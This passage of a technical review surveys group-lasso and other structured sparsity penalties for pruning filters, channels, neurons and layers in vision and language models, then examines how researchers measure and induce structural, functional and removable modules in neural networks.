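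The contrast was sharpest in a small language model, NanoGPT, trained on Shakespeare's text with one group per attention head. Plain gradient descent on the group lasso set no head's weights to zero. At high penalty strengths, the heads with the longest and shortest weight vectors ended up with similar lengths, so the penalty had shrunk all the heads instead of removing some. Gating removed more heads as $\lambda$ rose, and it could remove far more than the group lasso with pruning before performance dropped. Kolb and colleagues recommend three or four factors, which usually did better than two. They have not tried the method in training large foundation models, where training a sparse network from scratch is often impractical.

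## Group penalties in vision models: removing filters, neurons and layers

Researchers were removing parts of neural networks long before they tried the group lasso on them. Mozer and Smolensky (1988) removed whole neurons that had little influence on the output. LeCun and colleagues (1990) used second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much each weight mattered, then deleted the least important ones. Weigend and colleagues (1991) added a term to the training loss that favours eliminating weights, so the network became sparser while it learned. Alvarez and Salzmann note that scoring every weight or neuron separately required too much computation as networks grew, and that a penalty on individual weights still leaves the designer to choose the number of neurons.

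A group penalty acts during training, as Weigend's did, but it can remove larger parts. Which parts it removes depends on how the experimenter groups the weights. In *Fast ConvNets Using Group-wise Brain Damage* (2015), the groups were positions within the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The filters started as squares, and the penalty removed mostly the outer positions, leaving the filters smaller and roughly circular. The penalty doesn't favour circles, so the shape came from the data.

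### Filters, channels, shapes and layers

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared several groupings. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array $W_{n,c,i,j}$, where $n$ is the filter, $c$ is the input channel it reads, and $i,j$ is the position in the small grid of weights. Each way of slicing the array gives the group lasso something different to delete:

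| Group | Weights in one group | What disappears when the group is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | $W_{n,:,:,:}$ | One filter and the channel it produces |
| Channel | $W_{:,c,:,:}$ | The layer's use of one input channel |
| Shape | $W_{:,c,i,j}$ | One grid position for one input channel, in every filter |
| Depth | The whole array | The layer |

Deleting a filter also makes weights in the next layer useless, because a filter of zeros produces a channel of zeros, and multiplying that channel by any weights still gives zero. Wen and colleagues therefore penalised filters and channels together. Every weight belongs to one filter group and one channel group, so the groups overlap, unlike those in the previous section.

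The first test used LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The penalty cut the first layer from 20 filters to 5 and the second from 50 to 19. The error was 0.8%, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary network, a difference of about ten images in a test set of 10,000. Each remaining filter in the second layer used 4 of the original 20 channels, so the layer needed $\frac{19}{50} \times \frac{4}{20} = 7.6\%$ of its original arithmetic and ran 5.2 times faster. A stronger penalty left 3 filters in the first layer and 12 in the second, with an error of 1.0%.

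With shape groups, the same network kept its error at 1.0% while each first-layer filter shrank from 25 weights to 7, which fit in a 2×4 rectangle. In a fully connected network for the same digits, Wen and colleagues grouped each neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. About 40% of the input pixels lost all their connections, mostly near the edges of the image, where there is rarely ink.

Deleting a whole layer is harder, because in a plain network no signal would get past the gap. Wen and colleagues used a ResNet, in which shortcuts carry each block's input around the block and add it to the output, so the signal still gets through if the penalty empties a layer inside the block. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their 20-layer ResNet had an error of 8.82%. The penalty cut the network to 18 layers, with an error of 7.40%, slightly better than an ordinary 32-layer ResNet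 at 7.51%. But a penalised network that kept all 20 layers did only slightly worse than the 18-layer one, so most of the improvement seems to come from training with the penalty and fine-tuning afterwards, rather than from having fewer layers.

### Why scattered zeros save little time

The paper's best-known result is that AlexNet's convolutional layers ran 5.1 times faster on a CPU and 3.1 times faster on a GPU. The network was trained on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Wen and colleagues also trained AlexNet with an L1 penalty on individual weights and compared the two versions at nearly equal error. The speed-ups below are averages over the five convolutional layers, and a value below 1 means the sparse network was slower than the original.

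| Penalty | Error | CPU speed-up | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.63% | 1 | 1 |
| L1, no loss of accuracy | 42.51% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Group lasso, no loss of accuracy | 42.53% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| L1, stronger | 44.67% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Group lasso, stronger | 44.66% | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The large speed-ups came with a loss of two percentage points of accuracy. Without that loss, the group lasso made the layers only 1.4 times faster. Averaging the speed-ups over layers also overstates the overall gain, because the first layer hardly sped up. If all five layers had originally taken the same time, the stronger group lasso would have made them 2.9 times faster in total on the CPU, less than the average of 5.1.

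The group lasso clearly beat L1 on speed, although L1 produced more zeros. This is because software usually computes a convolution by multiplying two matrices. The weight matrix has one row for each filter and one column for each grid position in each input channel, so filter groups are its rows and shape groups are its columns. When whole rows and columns are zero, the program can drop them and multiply a smaller matrix with the same fast routines.

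Scattered zeros leave the matrix the same size. To skip them, the program has to store each remaining weight with its position and look up the matching inputs one by one. These irregular memory accesses can take longer than the skipped multiplications would have.

In AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, the group lasso removed 84.7% of the columns and 46.9% of the rows, leaving about 8% of the matrix and 12 times fewer multiplications. The layer ran 9.7 times faster on the CPU and 4.0 times faster on the GPU. L1 set 96.6% of the layer's weights to zero, leaving 29 times fewer multiplications, but the layer ran only 3.8 times faster on the CPU and no faster on the GPU.

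In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) still find that structured pruning runs much better on current hardware, while unstructured pruning preserves more accuracy for the same number of deleted weights. They add that production systems do not yet make full use of any kind of sparsity.

### Removing neurons and inputs

Alvarez and Salzmann used one group per neuron and set the penalty strength to 0.102 in the first three layers and 0.255 in the rest. They tested the penalty on ImageNet with a version of VGG-B and with Dec8, a network whose filters are one-dimensional strips. Dec8 normally has 512 neurons per layer, and they also tried 640 and 768.

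| Network | Neurons deleted | Parameters deleted | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-B version | 12.7% | 27.4% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Dec8, 512 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Dec8, 640 | 10.1% | 19.1% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Dec8, 768 | 26.8% | 48.3% | 68.1% | 68.0% |

The often-quoted figure of up to 80% fewer parameters comes from recognising single letters and digits, a much easier task than ImageNet. On that task, the penalty removed 55% of the neurons, and accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.1%. On ImageNet, the reductions ranged from 3% to 48%, depending mainly on how oversized the network was at the start. The three versions of Dec8 ended with averages of roughly 495, 575 and 560 neurons per layer, so the two wider ones shrank to about the same size.

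Every model used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of an accuracy difference is due to chance. When Alvarez and Salzmann tried 20 pairs of penalty strengths on the widest Dec8, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.33 points, so the gains of 1.6 and 1.7 points are probably real. Shrinking every layer by a quarter without a penalty gave 65.8% for the 640-neuron version, so choosing which neurons to remove, and how many from each layer, worked better than shrinking all layers equally.

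A group of incoming weights cannot delete an input to the network, because inputs have no incoming weights. Scardapane and colleagues grouped outgoing weights instead, so the same penalty can remove a hidden neuron or a pixel. On MNIST, they compared the sparse group lasso with L1 and squared L2 in a network with 800 hidden neurons, averaging over 25 runs and setting tiny weights to zero after training:

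| Penalty | Pixels kept, of 784 | Hidden neurons kept, of 800 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 676 | 654 | 98% |
| L1 | 658 | 243 | 97% |
| Sparse group lasso | 582 | 146 | 97% |

The sparse group lasso dropped about 200 pixels, mainly from the blank margins. On electric motor data with only 48 input measurements, it dropped almost none. The penalty removes inputs only when the data contain some that the task does not need.

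Zhou, Alvarez and Porikli (2016) wanted to reduce memory use, so in *Less is More* they penalised the layers with the most parameters. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons each and contain about 89% of its parameters. The penalty removed 77% of the neurons in the first and 60% in the second, which cut the whole network's parameters by 76.8%. AlexNet's error rose from 45.57% to 46.14%. A weaker penalty removed 55% of the parameters and lowered the error to 44.58%. Removing neurons from these layers saves a lot of memory but much less time, because the convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic.

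Zhou and colleagues also found that ReLU and momentum affect how many neurons reach zero and stay there. ReLU helps because an emptied ReLU neuron gets no gradient that could move it away from zero, and adding ReLUs to LeNet's convolutional layers led to more deleted neurons. Momentum carries part of each earlier update into the next one, so it can push a neuron away from zero after the penalty has emptied it. When they reset the momentum of neurons that had reached zero, more of them stayed there and accuracy did not suffer.

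### One number per channel

Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, used a simpler way to delete channels. They put an L1 penalty on the learned scales $\gamma$ of batch normalisation instead of a group lasso on the filters, so one number represents all the weights of a channel. After training, they deleted the channels with the smallest scales across the whole network, then trained the smaller network further to recover any lost accuracy.

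Removing 70% of the channels of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 cut its parameters by 88.5% and its arithmetic by 51%, while the error went from 6.34% to 6.20%. The time to process a batch of 64 images on a GPU fell from 9 to 5 milliseconds, roughly in proportion to the saving in arithmetic. The penalty was largely responsible for separating the channels to keep from those to delete. Without it, the channscales were spread fairly evenly, but at the penalty strength used for this network, almost all of them were close to zero.

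Liu and colleagues also repeated the procedure on the smaller network. After several rounds, the VGG network had 1,034 of its original 5,504 channels and an error of 5.96%. The pruning was very uneven across layers. The second layer kept 62 of its 64 channels, while each of seven later layers went from 512 to 32.

On MNIST, the network slimming of Liu and colleagues did about as well as the group lasso of Wen and colleagues. Slimming removed 84.4% of the parameters with an error of 1.49%, while the group lasso removed 83.5% with an error of 1.53%. The difference in error amounts to four test images. The group lasso kept 434 of the 784 input pixels and left 174 and 78 neurons in the hidden layers. Slimming kept every pixel, because it penalises scales on neurons and pixels have none, and it left 100 and 60 hidden neurons.

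Liu and colleagues used ordinary subgradient steps, so their method needs a threshold and a round of retraining. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (Bui, Xue and colleagues, 2023) replaced these steps with a proximal method, which made the threshold unnecessary and the retraining optional.

### When a small norm misleads

All these methods treat a group with small weights as unimportant, so the objections from Ye and colleagues about rescaling and batch normalisation apply to them. Ye and colleagues criticise Wen's work by name, and Wen's ResNet used batch normalisation after its convolutions.

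In *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration*, He, Liu and colleagues (2018) objected that pruning by norm works well only if the norms in a layer vary a lot and the smallest are close to zero. They found that most filters in the last convolutional layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 had norms between 0.8 and 1.0, and the smallest norm was about 0.8. A threshold there would separate filters with nearly equal norms, and even those with the smallest norms might contribute a good deal.

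He et al. proposed deleting the filters that the others could best replace. In each layer, their method removes the filters with the smallest total distance to all the others, since these lie near the middle of the set. Suppose a layer has four filters with two weights each: $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Pruning by norm deletes the fourth because it is the shortest, with length 1, even though it is the only one with a negative weight. The method of He et al. deletes the third, which has length 2.1 but is the average of the first two.

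The measured benefit was small. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, He's geometric-median method reached 91.09% accuracy and a norm-based method reached 90.83%, both with 42% less arithmetic. The standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.31 points, so the gap could be due to chance. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference* (2020) also found the geometric median only slightly more accurate than pruning by magnitude. *Resource-Aware Neural Network Pruning Using Graph-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a more flexible alternative, a learned pruning policy, which compressed a ResNet-56 17% better than ranking by magnitude at the same accuracy.

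He's measurements are a weaker objection to networks trained with a group penalty, because the penalty drives some norms to zero and so creates the missing spread. Duplicate filters are still a problem. If two filters with large norms do the same job, their norms don't show that the network needs only one of them. Alvarez and Salzmann raised this problem with their own method a year later, in *Compression-aware Training of Deep Networks* (2017). They note that a group penalty acts on each unit separately and doesn't explicitly model redundancy between units. They obtained more compact networks by taking interactions within a layer into account.

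### Coupled groups and recent comparisons

Shortcuts make it harder to delete a single channel. A ResNet adds a block's input to its output, channel by channel, so both must have the same number of channels. Deleting channel 7 from one layer's output therefore requires deleting channel 7 from every other layer that adds to the same sum, along with the weights applied to it. Liu and colleagues avoided this by selecting which incoming channels each layer uses.

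DepGraph (2023) traces these links automatically and collects the linked parameters into groups. *Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks* (2025) defines such a group as all the parameters that must be pruned together to keep the network consistent. In such networks the architecture largely determines the smallest group that a program can delete, so the experimenter has less freedom to choose it. The groups can also differ greatly in kind. *AgenticPruner* (2026) describes a later refinement, isomorphic pruning, which ranks groups only against others with the same structure, because the scores of an attention block and an MLP block are not comparable.

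Recent papers still use group penalties, often in modified forms. *GoPrune* (2025) uses the $\ell_{2,p}$ norm, which raises each group's length to a power $p$, much as D-Gating does. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was comparable to that of ADMM, an unstructured pruning method, and its pruning was about 1.7 times as fast on average. This figure does not measure how fast the pruned networks run. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) builds each layer's filters from a shared set of components and puts the same kind of penalty on the coefficients, which removes whole output channels.

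*SoU-RHS* (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel, 2026), the most direct recent comparison, is less favourable to the group lasso. It compares Wen's penalty and network slimming with its own Bayesian method on four image datasets. The Bayesian method learns a probability distribution over each filter's scale, initially assuming that most filters are negligible and a few are large. It produced substantially smaller networks than either older method, with competitive accuracy, and ended with similar numbers of filters whether the layers started with 128, 256 or 512.

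The comparison was not entirely even, however. The networks with the older penalties trained for 500 epochs, and the Bayesian ones for 4,000. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel also avoided batch normalisation in their own method, because it would cancel the filter scales that decide what to prune. But they used it in the group lasso networks, where it cancels the length of each filter's weights, which was the pruning criterion. The group lasso may therefore have done worse than it would have without this problem. They also tried only two penalty strengths.

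### The missing test for skills

The experiments strongly support the first of the four claims, that a penalty can empty many groups while the network still performs well. They provide little evidence about the second, that the surviving groups correspond to skills. Wen, Alvarez and Salzmann, Scardapane, Zhou, Liu, Ye and their co-authors all judged their networks by measures such as accuracy, number of parameters, memory and speed. None of them deleted a surviving group to see whether accuracy fell more on some classes than on others. They also applied the penalty while training on all the data for the task, so a filter that helped with every class was at least as likely to survive as one that helped with a single class.

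The smallest networks must have shared filters between classes. Wen's LeNet recognised ten digits with five filters in its first layer, so the digits could not each have had their own filter. Wen and colleagues describe these filters as detectors of strokes, which many digits have in common. Sharing is most likely in early layers, though, and later layers could still be more specialised.

Liu and colleagues could usually prune somewhat less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that the larger number of classes may be the reason. Even if it is, the result doesn't show whether each class has its own channels, because a network would need more channels for more classes even if all the classes shared them.

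Ye and colleagues came closest to removing skills. They reasoned that some of a network's channels should become unnecessary when it moves from a large task to a smaller one. They took a network trained on several datasets and pruned it while training it to separate the foreground of an image from the background. Pruning removed 86% of its parameters, and its scores improved on four of five test sets by about 2 to 5 points. On the fifth, whose images may contain several foreground objects, its score fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. This resembles narrowing, but Ye and colleagues did not test what else the original network could do, or whether the pruned network had lost those abilities.

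## What makes a set of neurons a module

To test whether the groups of neurons that survive a penalty match skills, an experimenter must first define what counts as a match. Researchers usually discuss this in terms of modules, but they use the word in three senses. A structural module has many connections between its own neurons and few to the rest of the network. A functional module specialises in some task. A removable module is one whose deletion removes one skill and spares the others. A set of neurons can be a module in one sense but not in the others.

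### How to measure each kind

Structural modules are visible in the weights alone, without running the network. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, sort the input and output neurons of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and define its clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

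If a layer has two clusters, each with one internal weight of 2, and a single weight of 1 runs between them, the share of squared weight inside clusters is $C = (4+4)/(4+4+1) = 0.89$. Random weights split into $k$ equal clusters give a $C of about $1/k$, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance with two clusters but well above chance with four.

Network scientists more often use a measure called $Q$, the fraction of connections inside modules minus the fraction expected if connections were random. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with chance by shuffling the weights of trained networks. Large ImageNet classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, so ordinary training already produces some structure.

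Finding functional modules requires data, because specialisation depends on what the network does with its inputs. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a module's activations and see which tasks it can do. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, score a module by comparing a measure $M$ on its own task and on another module's task:

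$$S = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}.$$

If the probe is right 90% of the time on the module's own task and 30% on the other, $S = 0.5$. Equal accuracy on both tasks gives $S = 0$. Another approach is to cluster neurons that behave alike, either in how they respond to inputs or in how they affect outputs. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.) found little agreement between the clusters these two kinds of similarity produce.

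Testing whether a module is removable requires deleting it. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) delete a module from an image classifier and subtract the accuracy drop on other classes from the drop on the classes associated with that module. The size of each drop matters as well as the gap between them. Drops of 22 and 11 points give the same gap as drops of 11 and 0, but only the second deletion leaves accuracy on the other classes unchanged.

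### Keeping a part and deleting a part

A set of neurons is sufficient for a skill if the skill still works when the experimenter keeps only that set. It is necessary if the skill fails when the experimenter deletes only that set. Most experiments apply these tests within one layer and leave the other layers intact, so "sufficient" usually means sufficient in combination with the other layers.

The two tests can give different results, as in this small invented network. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and it has two skills and three ReLU neurons: $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x$ and $h_3 = y$. The skill "One" is to answer yes when $x = 1$, and the network answers yes if $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. The skill "Both" is to answer yes when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and the network answers yes if $h_2 + h_3 > 1.5$.

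| Part | If only this part remains | If only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | One works, Both fails | One works, Both works |
| $h_3$ | One fails, Both fails | One works, Both fails |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | One works, Both fails | One fails, Both fails |
| $h_2$ and $h_3$ | One works, Both works | One works, Both fails |

The neuron $h_1$ is sufficient for One but not necessary, because One can also be computed from $h_2$. The neuron $h_3$ is necessary for Both but not sufficient, because Both also depends on $x$. Together, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are necessary and sufficient for Both, and deleting them leaves One intact. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ is necessary and sufficient for One, but deleting it also breaks Both, so being necessary and sufficient does not make a set of neurons removable.

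Accuracy can also stay high after a network loses a skill. Without $h_3$, the network answers no to every Both question, which is right for three of the four possible inputs. The skill is gone even though accuracy is 75%, so an experimenter has to compare the result with guessing rather than with zero.

The same problem arises in activation patching, a technique that copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component that is active only if A and B are both active. Corrupting either A or B changes the output, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search finds at most part of an "and" arrangement if it restores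 components one at a time and discards those that seem irrelevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining restoration with ablation and checking the result on new examples.

Narrowing a network to certain skills works only if the neurons kept are sufficient for those skills, since all the others are deleted. Removing a skill requires that the deleted neurons be necessary for it and that the network's other skills still work without them.

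### Copies, shared layers and composite skills

Backup parts can hide a part's importance during ablation, and they also make removal harder because a removable module must include every copy, such as both $h_1$ and $h_2$ for One. Deleting neurons one at a time won't find the copies. Testing combinations takes much longer, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 possible pairs and a skill may have more than two copies. Duplicates are less of a problem for narrowing, which can keep either copy.

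Suppose two skills share a first layer but have separate neurons in the second. Each skill's second-layer neurons form a removable module because they are necessary for that skill and deleting them spares the other. They are not sufficient, since the skill also needs the first layer. That shared layer stays in the network after the deletion and can contain much of what the skill needs, so the skill may come back quickly if someone trains new second-layer neurons.

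A network can lose a skill and keep the simpler skills it is built from, but not the other way around. For example, it can't lose subtraction and keep long division unless it has another way to subtract. The same is true of Both and One. An experimenter could cut the connections from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the answer for One and leave Both working, but this would only suppress One, because $h_2$ would still carry the value of $x$.

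From here on, "module" alone means a part of the network that, together with any shared layers, is sufficient to perform a function. A removable module must also contain every copy of that function, and deleting it must not damage skills that don't depend on that function.

### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha and colleagues train for structural modules directly. They divide a layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and add clusterability to the ordinary loss:

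$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C.$$

The blocks can be arbitrary because the neurons in such a layer are interchangeable before training. Unlike a sparsity penalty, $C$ does not change when all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the network can improve it only by moving weight into the blocks.

Golechha and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. It separated the weights effectively. In Pythia-70m with four clusters, two epochs of fine-tuning raised clusterability from 0.24, about the chance level of 0.25, to 0.97. The addition network solved its task completely with no weight between clusters.

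Clustering also made circuits smaller. To find the circuit for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, they removed connections one by one as long as performance on that class did not drop. Circuits in the unclustered network had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered one. By their count, the loss penalises only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so zeroing those weights could not account for the difference. This suggests that the network reorganised its computation. They ran this test only on small image classifiers because the search takes a lot of compute.

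The effect on accuracy is less clear. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall, but report that the clustered Gemma model did worse on chemistry questions. For GPT-2, they measured how far each layer could be clustered before performance suffered, which doesn't show how much full separation would reduce performance. Rossigneux and Haroun later applied the same loss to a larger image classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, was 57.67%, compared with 58.77% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 it was 49.00%, compared with 47.76%, a difference within the variation between runs.

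More importantly, Golechha and colleagues conclude that separating the weights did not increase specialisation. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024), a workshop version of this work, had reported that the clusters learned different, disjoint circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The 2025 paper confirms that some clusters specialise. For example, one is both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But when the researchers divided an ordinary network into clusters, those specialised in classes too. In Gemma, clusters hardly specialised in types of chemistry problem, with or without the loss. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may be at the wrong scale.

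Their GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and the appendix describe the same measurements differently. According to the main text, most examples in the clustered model are solvable by only one or two clusters, but the appendix reports that three of the four clusters could each solve many examples alone.

### Penalising long connections

Fixed blocks require the experimenter to choose the number of modules. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, avoid this by giving every neuron a position and penalising connections according to their length. They adapted the idea from work by Liu, Gan and Tegmark in 2023 and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $d_s$ is a constant that adjusts how much distance matters, the penalty is

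$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\bigl(1 + (d_{ij} - d_s)\lvert w_{ij}\rvert\bigr).$$

The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. Ignoring distance, one weight of 2 has a penalty of $\log 3 = 1.10$, while two weights of 1 have a total penalty of $2\log 2 = 1.39$. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases.

Two neurons that work together may start far apart, so the program also moves neurons during training. It periodically selects the neurons with the most total weight in each layer and swaps each one into the position that most reduces the penalty. The networks became most modular when Soligo and colleagues used both the distance penalty and the swaps.

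The agents had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved around small grids, avoiding obstacles or going to the correct one of two keys. Soligo and colleagues trained them with the penalty, deleted the weakest weights and neurons, and then trained them further without the penalty. The networks split into modules for different directions of movement. For example, the module that read horizontal positions controlled moves left and right. In the key task, both modules still shared the input that identifies the correct key, even under the strongest penalties, because both needed it.

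One method for finding modules automatically adapts the Louvain algorithm, which groups neurons to raise the modularity score $Q$. On neural networks, Louvain tends to split modules between layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. The adapted version leaves out the inputs at first, then merges neighbouring modules as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first is isolation, the share of a module's total connection weight that is internal. The second is the agreement between these modules and a separate grouping of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The method therefore looks for sets of neurons that are modules both structurally and functionally.

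They then tested the modules by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it. In one three-dimensional network this cut forward and backward moves by 83%, and in one network for the key task it cut up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. In the obstacle tasks, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves.

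These are good removable modules, but at the penalty strength where they appeared, success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The number of parameters fell by about 90% or more, and training took 17% longer. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because horizontal and vertical movement depend on different inputs and lead to different outputs. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, which has no such division, it learned a single module.

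### When separate structure leads to separate functions

Béna and Goodman built a network to study this relationship under controlled conditions. It has two modules with dense internal connections, and each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. It can therefore solve the task if each module recognises its own digit and receives a single bit from the other module indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

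The experimenters control the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that exist. If each module has $n$ neurons, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so a fraction $1/(1+p)$ is inside. Chance would put half of them there, which gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

$Q$ is zero when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 when almost none do.

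A network can look strongly modular in its weights while both modules do both jobs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), networks with 100 neurons per module showed little or no specialisation at a $Q$ of 0.35, which means about 18% of the possible connections between modules were present. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above a $Q$ of 0.49, where 1% of those connections remained, or about 100 in each direction, for a task that needs one bit. The third measure, based on which weights a subtask needs, rose earlier but did not grow much until about 0.4. Béna and Goodman repeated the study with 25 neurons per module and found only weak specialisation even above 0.4.

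The later study also found that specialisation fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then revealed a lot about the other. Specialisation rose when each module received a separate input. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both. This gives some reason to expect that a sparsity penalty, which also makes neurons scarce, could encourage specialisation in multitask networks. However, Béna and Goodman fixed the boundary between the modules in advance, which a group lasso does not do.

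During a single run, the modules specialised in their own digits at first, then lost much of that specialisation once they exchanged information over many connections. Tests of specialisation only a few steps apart can therefore give different results.

### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun conclude from such results that training should target how a network uses its modules and leave the weights between them unpenalised. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into $K$ modules and measures how strongly each responds to an image by the length of its activation vector, $E_k$. It then converts these lengths into probabilities:

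$$q_k = \frac{e^{E_k/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{E_m/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the strongest response. Only the module with the highest probability passes its activations on, and the rest output zero. This is called top-1 selection.

The training loss has two extra terms based on entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k\log q_k$, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly:

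$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\bigl(\text{average of } H(q) \text{ over images} - H(\text{average of } q \text{ over images})\bigr).$$

The average entropy per image is low when each image clearly favours one module. The entropy of the distribution averaged over all images is high when different images favour different modules, which prevents one module from being favoured for most images.

With two images and two modules, if the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, the expression in brackets is $0.325 - 0.693 = -0.368$. It is zero if the same module is more probable for both images, or if the modules are equally probable for each image. Neither term uses class labels, whereas some other methods assign skills to modules by labelling the data.

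With four modules in the second of three hidden layers, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 57.84%, about one point below the 58.77% for ordinary training. The mutual information between the choice of module and an image's class, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, was 0.649, compared with 0.036 for ordinary training and 0.049 for the clusterability loss. The maximum with four modules is $\log 4 = 1.386$. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

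Rossigneux and Haroun object that the clusterability loss damages accuracy and does not produce specialised functions. Their own figures do not support the claim about accuracy, since the clustered network's 57.67% is almost the same as their 57.84%. Golechha and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about specialisation in their own method. The two groups disagree over whether separating the weights is a useful step towards separating functions, perhaps with clusters at a better scale, or the wrong target altogether.

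The mutual information scores favour the second view, but they are not a neutral test. The competitive loss directly trains the network to activate different modules for different images, while the clusterability loss does nothing to make one module respond more strongly than another. The fact that the division followed classes is still informative, because sorting images by brightness would have satisfied the two entropy terms just as well.

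Deleting modules is a fairer comparison. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that it most often selected, then measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when they deleted that module:

| Training | Hidden layer | Drop on the module's classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clusterability | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
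| Competitive | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clusterability | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Competitive | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In the second layer, the gap is barely larger for competitive training than for ordinary training, and twice as large for clusterability. However, the clustered modules divided the classes very unevenly, with one module having 69 of the 100 classes in the second layer and 86 in the third. Competitive training gave each module between 23 and 28 classes and had the largest gap in the third layer. All these figures come from a single random seed.

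Rossigneux and Haroun's modules work best in later layers. When they applied competition to the first hidden layer, accuracy fell from 58.80% to 57.16% according to their table, although their text gives the loss as 3.04 points. Accuracy rose slightly when they applied it to the second and third layers. They attribute the difference to the first layer's general features, which many classes need, as when two skills share a first layer.

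Top-1 selection makes each module sufficient for the images for which it is selected, given the rest of the network. In a control experiment, all modules stayed active during training, with the entropy terms kept. The modules still carried information about classes but worked poorly when used one at a time, so specialisation alone did not make them sufficient.

Sufficiency did not make the modules removable either. Deleting a second-layer module left much of the unwanted skill in place and damaged other skills. A comparable network with competition in both layers was 59.42% accurate. If the network in the deletion test started near that level, the classes assigned to the deleted module kept an average accuracy of about 37%, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy on other classes fell by 11 points.

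## Whether sparsity penalties separate skills during multitask training

The clusterability loss and the competitive loss each contain a term that rewards modules directly. A sparsity penalty does not, but there is an argument that it should produce modules anyway. An ordinary network has many more weights than it needs, so it can spread every skill over all of them. With a sparsity penalty, training removes weights that lower the task loss by less than they add to the penalty. Each skill should then use a small set of connections, and skills that need different computations should use different sets.

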